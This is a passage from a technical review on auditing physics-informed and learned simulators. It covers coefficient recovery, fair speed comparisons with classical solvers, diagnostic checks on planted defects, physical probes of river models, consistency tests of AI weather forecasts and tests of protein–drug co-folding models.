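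McShannon and Dietrich tested the method on a standard flow problem, a square box of fluid with a sliding lid. They trained networks at a Reynolds number of 150 but documented the value as 100. The estimates of the Reynolds number were between 149 and 152 for these networks, and between 99 and 103 for networks actually trained at 100.

The training loss can be misleading. In another test, networks trained at a Reynolds number of 600 but documented as 400 had a lower average loss after 100,000 Adam steps than correctly documented ones (0.0040 against 0.0066). One reason is that a higher Reynolds number means a smaller ν, which shrinks the viscous part of the residual. The average normalised residual was higher for the misdocumented networks at every stage, although at first the difference was within the variation between runs.

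McShannon and Dietrich test whether a discrepancy is larger than chance would produce by dividing the domain into 64 tiles and recomputing ν̂ on random selections of them. They select whole tiles because residuals cluster around features such as shocks, so neighbouring points are not independent. The test flags a network if ν̂ differs from the documented value by more than 2.576 times the spread of these estimates.

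On Burgers' equation, the test wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct networks. After a typical amount of training, it caught every network whose coefficient was wrong by 2% or more, and 9 of the 12 that were wrong by 1%. The 2% detection limit applies only to this equation, and it is approximate because each setting had only six networks and the test missed one with a 2% error after further training.

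The estimate is less accurate when the network solves its equation poorly. In the standard box problem, the velocity jumps at the corners of the lid. A smooth network can't reproduce that jump, and the recovered coefficient was off by 11.9%. The error was 0.085% when the lid speed fell smoothly to zero at the corners. The flow can be inaccurate even when the coefficient is correct. Networks trained at the correct Reynolds number of 400 differed from published velocities by 10 to 63%.

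The method works less well when the coefficient is also part of the architecture. In the singularity search described earlier, the rate λ appears both in the equation and in the formulas that shape the network's output. When McShannon and Dietrich changed λ only in the equation, the estimate moved by only 45% of that change, because the architecture still biased it towards the original value. The normalised residual was more sensitive and revealed an error of 0.2%, but only when compared with a set of correct networks.

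When the documentation and the training code had the same wrong λ, the normalised residual looked normal for errors of up to 2%. The estimate accurately recovered the wrong value, so it would match the λ documented in the architecture. The audit checks whether the trained model matches its documentation, not whether either matches the real system, so it would also miss any other coefficient that is wrong in both the documentation and the training code.

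### An order for the checks

Checks that can invalidate the later ones should come first, and expensive ones last:

1. Confirm that the equation and its conditions have a single solution. This would catch the free rotation in the disc, but not a wrong coefficient.
2. Test identities, conservation laws and boundary values on fresh points, each with its own tolerance. A flow can pass all of these and still be the wrong flow.
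3. Compute the residual on fresh points, using a single field if possible, and compare it with the residual of a trivial prediction such as zero. This misses errors that the equation hardly reacts to, and it can reject a fairly accurate network with small ripples.
4. Estimate the coefficients and compare them with the documentation. This misses a value that is wrong in both places.
5. Train again from other random starts and, if the model includes a template, without the source. Agreement between runs misses any error they share, and the deletion test shows what the structure depends on but not whether it is accurate.
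6. Compute a certified bound if the equation has a known stability constant. It limits the error in solving the stated equation, but only measurements can show whether that equation describes the real system.

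## Auditing a learned simulator against a physics-based baseline

A learned simulator often does a job that a numerical solver can already do. Comparing their speed at equal accuracy shows whether the model is worth using. A comparison can also show how the model's behaviour departs from the physics, which matters even when its average error is small.

### Comparing speed fairly

A solver runs faster but less accurately on a coarser grid. In two dimensions, doubling the grid spacing leaves a quarter of the cells and usually allows time steps twice as long, so the work falls about eightfold. Three doublings, from a 256 × 256 grid to a 32 × 32 grid, make the solver about 500 times faster. When a fast but rough network is timed against the fine-grid solver that produced its training data, much of the apparent speed-up may therefore come from the difference in accuracy.

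McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for a fair comparison. The network and the solver must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the solver must be efficient for the equation being solved. They then searched for articles up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve fluid equations and compared its speed with that of a standard solver. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed to beat the solver, and 60 of those 76 (79%) broke at least one rule.

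They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, which won seven. Three of the four examples below involve *neural operators*, networks that map a whole input field, such as an initial state, to a solution, so one trained network can solve many related problems. The Fourier neural operator (FNO) and DeepONet are the best-known designs.

| Learned method | Problem | Reported result | Against a stronger solver |
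|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 2D flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet | 1D advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| DeepONet with a physics loss | 1D Burgers | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Coarse solver with learned parts | 2D flow | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |

These were mostly one- or two-dimensional problems with simple geometry, where classical solvers perform best. However, the FNO's remaining sevenfold lead came from running it on a GPU and the solver on a laptop CPU.

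McGreivy and Hakim left PINNs out of the count because they are known to be slower than standard solvers when the equation and its conditions are fully specified. An accurate PINN solution typically takes hours to days, while a standard solver takes between a fraction of a second and a few minutes. PINN articles rarely mention this difference. Of the 60 they sampled, 8% reported relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a solver.

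### Counting the cost of training

Even a fair comparison of running times leaves out the cost of making the training data and training the network. The number of uses needed to recover that cost is

N* = (data cost + training cost) / (solver time − network time),

where the solver time is for a solution as accurate as the network's. If the network is no faster, it never breaks even.

The review *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to the original FNO paper. The network took 0.005 seconds per flow and the solver took 2.2, a 440-fold difference. But generating the data and training the network took about 12 hours, so the break-even number of runs, N*, is about 20,000. The FNO paper's application needed 30,000 runs, which would have taken the solver about 18 hours, so the network was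 about 1.5 times faster overall.

They also measured N* for Darcy flow, the seepage of fluid through porous material. An FNO trained on 1,000 solutions had an error of 0.6 to 0.8% at every grid resolution they tried, because the amount of training data limited its accuracy. On a 64 × 64 grid, it took 0.68 milliseconds per problem, an equally accurate solver took 8.9 milliseconds, and N* was about 31,000. On a 512 × 512 grid, N* rose to about 920,000 because the finer grid made the network slower but no more accurate, so the solver could still match its accuracy on a coarse grid.

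The solver would finish 31,000 problems in under five minutes, so the choice between solver and network hardly matters on this problem unless someone needs millions of solutions. The timings also favour the network, because it ran on a GPU while the solver ran on a single CPU core.

Published benchmarks do not settle which network to use either. Huang and colleagues found that the FNO beat U-Net, another common architecture, on all eleven tasks in one benchmark suite, 43% of tasks in a second and 20% in a third.

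A classical solver is the recommended choice for any single problem that needs a reliable answer. Learned models become plausible when one training run serves many queries, when the data already exist, or when the problem has too many dimensions for a grid. Before training a neural operator, it is worth considering a *reduced-order model*, which solves the equation using a small set of typical solution shapes. It works well if a few shapes suffice. For this Darcy problem, matching the accuracy of the Fourier neural operator (FNO) took 125 to 335 shapes, so the neural operator had the advantage.

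Among hybrids, they rate the evidence as strongest for classical solvers with a learned correction or discretisation. However, the two studies they cite for speed-ups at equal accuracy are among the ten that McGreivy and Hakim repeated. One is in the last row of the table above, and its advantage disappeared. The other reported that its solver could use a grid four to eight times coarser than a standard method's, but the factor fell to between two and four against a better method. A hybrid that alternates between a neural network and a classical iteration looks more promising. On wave problems with over a million unknowns, one version was faster than a standard multigrid package with default settings.

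### Accepting a learned answer only if it does no worse

Sometimes a user has both a classical answer and a learned one, and must choose without knowing the truth. This is common in inverse problems, such as locating a heat source from a few temperature readings. Katende (2026), in *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty*, proposes computing an error bound for each answer:

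R = C × (data misfit + equation residual + boundary residual + noise level)^p.

The constants C and p come from a stability estimate, as in the error bounds for PINNs. The user keeps the learned answer only if

R_learned ≤ R_baseline + ε,

where ε is a tolerance set in advance, and otherwise returns the baseline. If both bounds are valid, the error of whichever answer the rule selects is at most R_baseline + ε. The baseline need not be accurate for this to hold.

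The name "no harm" is misleading because the rule compares error bounds rather than actual errors, so it can select the less accurate answer. Suppose the baseline has a bound of 5 and a true error of 1, and the learned answer has a bound of 4 and a true error of 3. The rule selects the learned answer, which triples the error, although the error stays below 5 as guaranteed.

In practice the rule mostly errs by rejecting learned answers that are better than the baseline. Katende ran 21,000 trials on recovering a source from scattered measurements. The rule accepted 1,235 learned answers, of which only 14 were worse than the baseline, and rejected 11,499 that were better. It therefore accepted fewer than one in ten of the improvements.

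Each candidate consists of a source and the field it should produce, and mismatches between the two explain the rejections. Katende made them slightly inconsistent in three-quarters of the trials, and the rule rejected every one of those candidates. In a separate example, the source was only 10% off, but the field had a ripple of 0.06 sin 15πx. Taking two derivatives multiplies the ripple by about 2,200, and the candidate's R was 9,045, compared with 5.4 for the baseline. Recomputing the field from the recovered source would remove such a ripple before the comparison.

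The trials are also limited because their "learned" answers came from adding random or deliberate errors to the true source, not from a trained network. The decisions used a modified R that scaled the equation residual to a twentieth of its value, so the theorem does not cover them. When test cases with known answers are available, comparing errors directly rejects fewer good models.

### Six ways to compare behaviour

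A model can predict well even when a function inside it is physically wrong. Huang and colleagues retrained a network built around a *Green's function*, which gives the effect at one point of a source at another. The network's predictions had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷, but the learned Green's function differed from the exact one by about 47%. Its value also changed when the two points were swapped, which should not happen for this equation.

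Most simulators contain no part that one can compare with a formula so directly, but one can test how they behave. Shikhman (2026), in *PDECheck*, describes software that does this for simulators that advance a field in time. Let Φ_t(u) be the true state a time t after state u, and F_t(u) the model's prediction. The main diagnostics are:

- *State error*, the usual measure of accuracy: ‖F_t(u) − Φ_t(u)‖ / ‖Φ_t(u)‖.
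- *Composition error*, the difference between one long step and two short ones: ‖F_s(F_t(u)) − F_{t+s}(u)‖ / ‖F_{t+s}(u)‖.
- *Energy-law violation*: |E(F_t(u)) − E(u)| / |E(u)| if energy should stay constant. If it can only fall, only increases count.
- *Mass-balance error*: |M₁ − M₀ + tB − tS| / (|M₀| + |M₁| + t|B| + t|S|). Here M₀ and M₁ are the total mass before and after, B is the rate of outflow through the boundary and S is the rate at which sources add mass.
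- *Disturbance response*: change the starting state by a small δ and compute the effect on the model, F_t(u + δ) − F_t(u), and on the true system, Φ_t(u + δ) − Φ_t(u). The error is the size of the difference between the two effects, divided by the size of the true one.
- *Scaling error*: for a linear equation, multiplying the input by λ should multiply the output by λ. The error is ‖F_t(λu) − λF_t(u)‖ / ‖λF_t(u)‖. Some nonlinear equations have scaling laws too, usually with a change in the time.

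The state error and the disturbance response need a reference solution, while the other four checks need only the model and the equation. A full audit at two prediction times takes 12 runs of the model, compared with two for the state error alone.

### Four planted defects

To see which tests catch which faults, Shikhman took a system with an exact solution and broke it in four ways. The system is a dye that drifts round a loop of length 1 while spreading out,

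∂u/∂t + 0.3 ∂u/∂x = 0.02 ∂²u/∂x²,

starting from a constant level of 1 with gentle waves on top. The disturbance is a finer wave, 0.001 cos 6πx. The errors at t = 0.2 were:

| Defect | State | Composition | Mass balance | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen: the output equals the input | 7.3% | 0 | 0 | 383% |
| Faulty clock: the model runs for t + 0.75t² | 0.90% | 0.44% | 0 | 24.5% |
| Spreading four times too strong | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 98.6% |
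| Source leak: the model adds 0.4t everywhere | 7.9% | 0 | 3.8% | 0 |

The frozen model passes the composition test because it leaves the state unchanged whether it is applied once or twice. It conserves mass because nothing enters or leaves, and its energy never rises. But it fails to reproduce the response to a disturbance. In the true system, the added wave shrinks to 24% of its original height and drifts 0.06 to the right, while the frozen model leaves its height and position unchanged, so the error is nearly four times the size of the true response. The state error is much smaller because the constant level of 1, which the frozen model gets right, makes up most of the state.

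The faulty clock turns a step of 0.2 into 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.23. The dye changes little in the extra 0.03, so the state error is below 1%. Two steps of 0.1 become 0.1075 each, for a total of 0.215. One step of 0.2 therefore ends at a different time from two steps of 0.1. The composition test detects this difference, but mass balance cannot, because the total mass is the same at every moment.

However, the composition test would miss a clock that always ran 15% fast, because one step of 0.2 and two of 0.1 would both end at 0.23. Shikhman confirmed this with trained networks by adding two faulty clocks, one steady and one drifting, that gave identical predictions at the final time, each with a state error of about 1%. The composition error was 11 times larger with the drifting clock than with the steady one on the heat equation, and 3.5 times larger on advection.

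The source leak adds 0.08 to the dye everywhere by t = 0.2. The mass rises from 1 to 1.08 with no source or inflow, and 0.08/(1 + 1.08) gives the 3.8% in the table. The energy, half the average of u², should fall but rises by about 15%. The leak passes the composition test because it adds the same total in one step or two. It passes the disturbance test because the model adds the same amount with and without the disturbance, so the leak cancels in the subtraction. It fails the scaling test because multiplying the input by 1.25 leaves the leak unchanged, which gives an error of about 1.5%.

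The model with excess spreading is the hardest to detect without a reference because it solves a different equation exactly, much like a PINN trained with the wrong viscosity. It therefore passes the composition and scaling tests and conserves total mass. Its energy also decreases, as it should, but too fast.

One can still catch it by checking the mass balance on part of the loop. Over the whole loop, every outflow is also an inflow, so B is zero whatever the model does. For half the loop, the equation determines the outflow, and the change in mass has to match it. The frozen model would fail this test too. For one of Shikhman's starting states, dye should leave the half from x = 0 to x = ½, but the frozen model keeps all of it there, an imbalance of about 0.9%.

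### Better agreement with worse predictions

The composition test is uninformative for a simulator with a fixed time step, because such a model predicts longer times by repeating its step. Four steps are the same as two steps followed by two more, however inaccurate each step is. The test applies to models that take the step length as an input, and it requires that they also receive the complete state. If a model receives the height of the water but not its velocity, the composition error may come from the missing velocity.

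Composition is easy to measure, so it could be added to the training loss. Shikhman tried this with FNOs on the advection (or convection) equation. For each of five random seeds, a network trained for 1,500 updates and then for 1,000 more, with or without a penalty on the difference between one step and two half-steps. Shikhman then picked versions with similar accuracy on validation data. T is the longest step the networks trained on.

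| Error | No penalty | Composition penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One step to time T | 0.227% | 0.260% |
| Composition error at T | 0.231% | 0.156% |
| Two half-steps to time T | 0.171% | 0.233% |
| Four steps to time 4T | 0.890% | 1.025% |

The one-step errors are close, but the composition errors differ by a factor of 1.48, with a 95% interval of 1.34 to 1.62. Testing accuracy alone would have missed most of this difference. The network with the lower composition error made worse predictions, both with two half-steps and over longer times.

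This is because composition error is the difference between two prediction errors, one from the long step and one from the two short steps. Training can reduce it by shrinking both errors or by making them more alike. Here the errors appear to have become more alike. If we treat the averages in the table as a single case, the correlation between the two errors rises from about 0.35 without the penalty to about 0.8 with it.

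All these errors are small, and the networks without the penalty would be usable. But the penalty had the same effect on Burgers' equation, lowering the composition error and raising the one-step error from 0.116% to 0.150%. A penalty on the equation's residual did better on advection, lowering the one-step error to 0.138%, the composition error to 0.136% and the error at 4T to 0.511%. On Burgers' equation, the residual penalty also lowered the one-step error but raised the error at 4T.

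Across the trained networks, composition error was only moderately correlated with long-run error on advection (0.46), and on the other two equations the correlation may well be zero. Other diagnostics can also improve while a model gets worse. When Shikhman blurred the output of an FNO on a two-dimensional advection problem, the scaling error fell from 2.0% to 1.8%, while the state error rose from 0.9% to 40%.

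### When the baseline is wrong or missing

A reference solution has its own errors. If it is off by 1% and the model differs from it by 3%, the model's true error is between about 2% and 4%. If the model differs by only 0.5%, the comparison cannot show which is more accurate.

One can estimate the reference solution's error by rerunning the solver on a grid twice as fine. For a second-order solver, whose error falls to a quarter when the grid spacing halves, the finer solution's error is about a third of the difference between the two solutions. This comparison does not reveal a mistake that both runs share, such as a wrong boundary condition.

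A second solver, written independently, can reveal such mistakes. When Huang and colleagues replicated the Green's function study, they wrote their own solver for one of its test problems and matched the stored solutions to within 0.003%. Another test problem was faulty because its mesh and data used different units of length, which made the source term in the equation practically vanish. A network then only had to interpolate from the boundary values, so a low error was not evidence that it could handle sources.

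The reference should also go through the same diagnostics as the model. On a simulated gas flow, the reference in PDECheck had a mass-balance error of 0.01% over the whole domain and 0.31% in one eighth of it, where the software has to estimate the flow through the smaller region's faces from coarse data. An FNO scored about 1.1% on both, clearly worse than the reference. On a magnetised fluid, the reference scored 0.41% in one eighth of the domain and a U-Net scored 0.39%. The test cannot distinguish these two scores, so the U-Net's result is not evidence that it has a fault or that its physics is better than the reference's.

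If no reference exists, the four diagnostics that do not need one can still prove a model wrong. They cannot prove it right, as the model with excess spreading shows. One can also manufacture an exact solution by choosing any smooth field and adding its residual to the equation as a source. For example, u = t sin x is not a solution of the heat equation ∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x², but it solves

∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x² + (1 + t) sin x

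exactly. This works for any solver, and for any learned model that accepts a source as an input.

The audit is harder when the solver is accurate but its equation does not describe the real system. A learned model that improves on the equation will differ from the baseline, and the audit will count the improvement as an error. For example, LSTMs predict river flow better than traditional models, so closeness to a traditional model would be a poor measure of their quality. Such cases can be settled only by comparing both models with measurements, as is done with learned and physics-based weather forecasts. The no-harm rule has the same weakness. It doesn't require an accurate baseline, but it computes both residuals from the same equation, so it can reject a learned answer that is closer to reality than the equation's own solution.

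## Testing the model on cases where physics fixes the answer

Physics often determines part of an answer that nobody has measured or simulated. If no rain falls on a river basin for two years, the river has to shrink. If bulky groups of atoms fill the pocket where a drug binds, the drug no longer fits. A *physical probe* tests a model on a case like these. It needs no reference solution, so it can cover conditions for which there are no data.

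### Designing a probe

The most useful test runs a model twice and changes one input. Suppose a river model runs on a year of weather, then again with 120 mm of rain added on one day in March. Before that day, the river must be the same in both runs. Afterwards, the extra water that has flowed out or evaporated, plus any extra still in the basin, must total 120 mm.

Other requirements sound like laws but hold only under certain conditions. One example is that the added storm must never lower the river on a later day. This holds for a simple water store that drains faster when it is fuller, but rain falling on snow can melt it early and leave less meltwater for May. The designer therefore has to work out the answer for the specific case, and here should choose a season without snow.

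The case should also be unlike the training data, because a model can handle a familiar case by recalling similar ones. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how little of the possible range a river record covers. It describes a basin's condition by six quantities, such as temperature and soil moisture, with ten levels each, which gives a million combinations. Forty years of daily data (14,610 days) cover at most 1.5% of them, though many of the rest would never occur in nature.

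The designer should set the pass mark before seeing any results. HydroTuring, a set of 37 probes for river models, uses 18 exact models that must pass and 59 deliberately broken ones that must fail to check its pass marks. One broken model loses 15% of its water but still reaches a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.93, against 0.97 for the intact version, so an ordinary accuracy score would not reveal the leak. The exact models balance their water budgets to within rounding error. HydroTuring allows an imbalance of 5%, but any limit between 2.6% and 15% would have given the same pass-or-fail results for the real models.

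Another broken model sets its stored water to whatever value balances the budget. It passes the balance test no matter what river flow it predicts, and only a check on the size of the store reveals the fault. A third model cannot produce more than 25 mm of flow a day. It fails the extreme-rain probe on six of ten random weather records and passes on the other four, so a test on a single record could easily miss the defect. Of the 120 ways to choose three of the ten records, only 4 would miss it.

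Some cases cannot be judged. If a model outputs only river flow, nobody can tell whether the missing water evaporated, stayed in the soil or vanished. HydroTuring marks these cases "not applicable" and keeps them separate from failures. Of the 1,184 combinations of model and probe, 474 passed, 131 failed and 579 had no verdict.

### River models

Li and colleagues tested three exact models, seven with learned components and 22 traditional ones. The learned models passed 74% of the probes that applied to them, and the traditional ones passed 76%. None of the 32 failed a long-term water-balance probe. In most failures, a model responded incorrectly to a changed input or produced stores or flows outside their physical limits.

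The most common failure came in a test in which 380 mm of water was withdrawn for irrigation over ten years, where 20 of 27 models showed no change. A model that does not use the withdrawal figure cannot respond to it, so "not applicable" might have been a fairer result.

One of the learned models was an LSTM with publicly released weights, from a line of models developed for global flood forecasting. It reports only river flow, so just 11 probes applied. It passed five and failed these six:

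| Change to the input | Response of the LSTM | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Largest storm made up to 10 times larger | 7% of the added rain reaches the river | at least 10% |
| No rain for two years | flow stays near 0.3 mm a day | flow must decline |
| Air 3°C warmer | flow falls 0.088 mm per mm of extra evaporative demand | at least 0.10 mm |
| Snow falls as rain | flow changes by 8.4% of the rain | at most 5% |
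| 120 mm storm added | flow later drops 0.18 mm a day below the original run | no drop |
| Same month in hourly steps | flow differs by 73.8% of the rain | at most 10% |

The first two failures are serious. Only 35 mm of 526 mm of added rain reached the river, although the soil in the test basin can hold just 320 mm. The LSTM probably never received this capacity as an input, because its basin attributes came from the generated weather or from training averages. But few real basins could absorb 93% of so much rain. In the dry test, the flow totaled about 220 mm over two years. The soil could have supplied that much, but the flow should have fallen as the soil emptied.

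The third and last failures are weaker evidence. In the warming test, warming lowered the flow, as it should, and the response was too small on only three of five weather records. Physics fixes the direction of this response, but its size depends on how dry the basin is. In the Great Lakes test described earlier, an LSTM's response to warming seemed too strong. In the hourly test, the LSTM had no input for the length of a time step, so it treated each hourly rate as a daily amount. Under HydroTuring's rules, models that do not support hourly data get no verdict, which would have been reasonable here.

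Li and colleagues conclude that the LSTM failed every test that moved its inputs outside the training range. But it passed one of the least natural tests, in which the weather stayed constant for three years and the predicted flow had to settle. It also predicted more flow from a wetter basin, and adding a storm did not change its predictions for the period before the storm.

Five training checkpoints of a network that conserves water by construction all balanced their water budgets to within 0.001%, but each failed between two and six other probes. In one checkpoint, doubling a storm produced 1.17 mm of extra flow for each extra millimetre of rain, which conservation allows if the extra 0.17 mm comes from water already stored in the model. Further training had made the physical behaviour worse, since this checkpoint came from late in training and failed six probes, while a much earlier one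 failed two.

### Skill and physical errors in weather forecasts

AI weather models learn mostly from *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. ERA5 is the most widely used. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, report that AI models now rival physics-based ones at ranges from a few hours to about a month, with a fraction of the computation. The AI models also produce well-calibrated *ensembles*, sets of forecasts whose spread shows the uncertainty. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, cite comparisons in which AI models beat the best physics-based forecasts up to ten days ahead while running 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

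Part of a model's good score can come from blurring its forecasts. As in the blood-flow example, muted predictions tend to have lower squared error when the details are uncertain, because a storm in the wrong place counts as two errors and a missing storm counts as one. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on daily forecasts for 2020. The AI model GraphCast retained realistic wind detail down to about 320 km after 12 hours, but only down to about 1,130 km after ten days. The limit stayed at 112 km for a leading physics-based forecast and at 315 km for NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale flow and uses a network for the rest.

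Kasteleyn and colleagues also looked for drift in quantities that should stay constant or follow the ERA5 reanalysis. Over ten days, the atmosphere in Pangu-Weather, another AI model, lost 2.7% of its water relative to ERA5. GraphCast gained 1.8%, and the physics-based forecast lost 1.0%. GraphCast also lost about 0.03% of its dry air, equivalent to a 0.3 hPa drop in average surface pressure, but its total energy drifted less than that of the physics-based forecast. NeuralGCM had the smallest drift in dry air, but this result means little because the team computed it with ERA5's surface pressure instead of the model's.

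Forecasts with similar errors in individual variables can also differ in physical structure. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rainstorms and tropical cyclones with ERA5, using 25 quantities such as moisture transport and rotation. For the cyclone Meari, two forecasts differed by at most 10% on each of 15 ordinary error measures but by 9.5 points out of 100 on physical structure. The team selected this case, so it shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often.

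### Supplying one correct variable

A more direct test is to correct one variable during a forecast and check whether the others adjust. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so temperature determines the thickness of each layer of the atmosphere between two pressures. One extra degree thickens the layer between 850 and 500 hPa by about 15.5 metres. Differences in the height of a pressure surface push air sideways, and away from the equator the Earth's rotation turns this push into wind along lines of equal height. In 1969, the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues therefore proposed that one could recover the wind from a history of correct temperatures.

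Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tried this with four AI models. Each ran freely for 30 days, long enough for its forecast to stop resembling the real weather. For the next 30 days, the team replaced the model's temperatures with reanalysis values every six hours and changed nothing else. In a separate run, they replaced the winds instead. The table shows the reduction in error compared with a free run, where negative numbers mean the error grew. The wind and height figures are for the 500 hPa level.

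| Model | Correct temperature: wind at 2°N | Correct temperature: height, four latitudes | Correct wind: temperature, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 52% | 66 to 82% | 69% |
| Prithvi WxC | 31% | 41 to 68% | 71% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 6% | 19 to 40% | 55% |
| GraphCast | −9% | −162 to 5% | 28% |

In three of the four models, a correction to one variable clearly improved the others. For these three, adding realistic measurement errors to the inserted temperatures hardly changed the wind results. Diggikar and colleagues think the tropical wind response of Aurora and Prithvi WxC confirms Charney's idea, since the usual balance between wind and pressure breaks down near the equator.

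The test has no clear pass mark, though, because the team compared the results with published experiments and did not put a physics-based model through the same procedure. Small improvements are also hard to interpret, because a model could cut its error by up to 29% just by blurring its winds towards the long-term average. After 30 days, a free forecast is about as far from the truth as a randomly chosen day, and two random days typically differ by √2 times as much as a day differs from the average. Larger improvements need real information from the temperatures, but a simple statistical formula linking temperature to wind could supply some of that too. Running such a formula as a baseline would show how much the models add.

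When the team inserted correct temperatures at all 37 of GraphCast's levels, its predicted wind near the South Pole reached nearly 1,900 metres per second, more than five times the speed of sound. Leaving out the top 11 levels prevented this, and the table uses that version. Correct temperatures combined with wrong winds make a state unlike any in the training data. A physics-based solver can still apply its equations to such a state, but GraphCast can rely only on what it learned from states in which temperatures and winds were consistent.

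Each result comes from one run that began on 1 February 2023, so differences of a few percentage points between models may be due to chance.

### Small errors and the movement of energy

In the atmosphere, a tiny disturbance grows fastest at small scales, especially in storm clouds, and then spreads to larger ones. This *butterfly effect* limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Chen and colleagues looked for it in 50 forecasts from each of four AI ensembles, all starting on 26 June 2021, and compared them with a physics-based ensemble. They measured how much the winds differed among the 50 forecasts at each length scale.

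At scales of 4,000 km and above, the differences grew realistically in all four AI ensembles. At 400 km, the three purely data-driven ensembles started with about as much spread as the physics-based one, which was already at its maximum. Their spread could not grow further, so the test could not determine whether they have the butterfly effect. Only the ensemble version of NeuralGCM started with little enough spread to test this, and its spread did not grow. This may be because its grid is too coarse. The grid points are about 155 km apart, so a 400 km wave covers fewer than three of them. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that AI ensembles miss the rapid early growth therefore rests mainly on one model. They also cite stronger evidence from earlier work, in which researchers added tiny disturbances to Pangu-Weather and Aurora and did not see the expected rapid growth.

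The second test concerned the flow of energy from small scales to large ones, which physicists expect in air that moves mostly in flat layers. In the physics-based ensemble, small-scale energy fell over several days while energy at the largest scales rose. Small-scale energy rose in two of the three data-driven ensembles, GenCast and AIFS-ENS, and changed little overall in the third, FourCastNet 3.

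NeuralGCM lost small-scale energy, and Chen and colleagues count this in its favour. But the energy may have disappeared rather than moved to larger scales, because NeuralGCM filters out fine detail to stay stable. It also had too little small-scale energy overall, while the other three models had realistic amounts. Computing the transfer between scales directly would show whether the energy moved or disappeared. Chen and colleagues stress that these models still produce skilful forecasts.

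### Warmer oceans and record-breaking weather

Climate questions take models further from their training data. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models that were trained on ERA5 data up to 2014 (one also used data from 2015 and part of 2016) and then simulated 1979 to 2024 from observed sea-surface temperatures. Most had smaller average errors than a physics-based model, although that model was never fitted to ERA5. Most also reproduced the effects of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, slightly better than the physics-based model did. Several underestimated the warming trend.

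The team then made the sea surface 2°C and 4°C warmer everywhere. Nobody has observed such a world, but physics-based models agree that the land should warm more than the sea. NeuralGCM and another model, DLESyM, came fairly close to this. Two others warmed land and sea about equally. Three more warmed the ocean too little and cooled the land, which is physically implausible.

The set-up may explain part of this. Sea-surface temperature has no value on land, so some models filled the gap with a constant, which stayed the same when the sea warmed. Two of the three models that cooled the land used a constant, but the third did not, and the two models that warmed evenly also used one. None of the eight received carbon dioxide levels as an input, because a model can use their steady rise to identify the date and learn when past events happened.

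Learned models can also fail to reproduce long cycles. Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability*, found that NeuralGCM and the AI climate model ACE2 reproduced tropical waves and the interaction between storms and the jet stream, but not the winds high above the equator that reverse direction over a cycle of about 28 months. Both models were trained on predictions from a few hours to a few days ahead. These winds barely change over that time, so errors in them would add little to the loss. Many physics-based models also fail to reproduce this cycle.

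Record-breaking weather tests how well a model extrapolates. Beucler and colleagues write that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on extremes beyond anything in their training data. Faulty training data can cause similar errors. In forecasts of Typhoon Saola in 2023, AI models predicted the track realistically for the first few days but predicted the storm's strength poorly. ERA5 itself misrepresents the strength of tropical cyclones. A small additional model recovered much of the missing skill from the surrounding weather in the forecasts, so the forecasts contained useful information about the storm's strength.

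### Changing the site where a drug binds

*Co-folding models* such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 predict the joint structure of a protein and a smaller molecule, such as a drug. They take as input the protein's amino acid sequence and the small molecule's chemical structure. Most also receive the sequences of related proteins, which provide evidence about the protein's shape.

In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested four co-folding models on an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the amino acids around the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In a second version they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket, and in a third they used amino acids with very different shapes and chemistry. The models mostly kept ATP in or near its original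 position, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

The phenylalanine version is the clearest test, because two atoms cannot occupy the same space however strongly the molecules attract each other. The glycine version is harder to score because ATP should bind much more weakly, but a co-folding model has to place it somewhere and has no way to predict that it drifts away. A fairer test would also check whether the model's confidence drops.

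Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, cites such results among the evidence that successful predictions depend on similarity to the training data. His own experiments examine the range of shapes Boltz-2 can produce. The model builds each structure from random noise, so a shape with probability p takes about 1/p attempts to appear. Hasyim's method changes part of the noise and uses an acceptance rule that steers the search towards rare shapes but still allows their true probabilities to be recovered. The model produced physically reasonable changes of shape, but it favoured shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concludes that it has both learned some physics and memorised structures. He did not repeat the binding-site test.

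Prediction accuracy may depend more on a model's exposure to a protein's family than on its memorization of individual proteins. In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) counted the structures from each protein's family in a public database, then tested predictions of how strongly small molecules bind. For the co-folding model Nesso-1, the correlation with measurements was 0.45 higher in families with more than 300 structures than in families with one. A simple model trained without the family being tested showed no such increase. In families with five structures or fewer, the simple model's correlation was 0.41 and Nesso-1's was 0.32.

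The pattern persisted when the researchers kept only proteins whose exact sequence appeared once in the database, so memorizing individual proteins cannot explain it. But they acknowledge that the number of structures is only a proxy for what a model saw in training, and well-studied families may be easier for other reasons.

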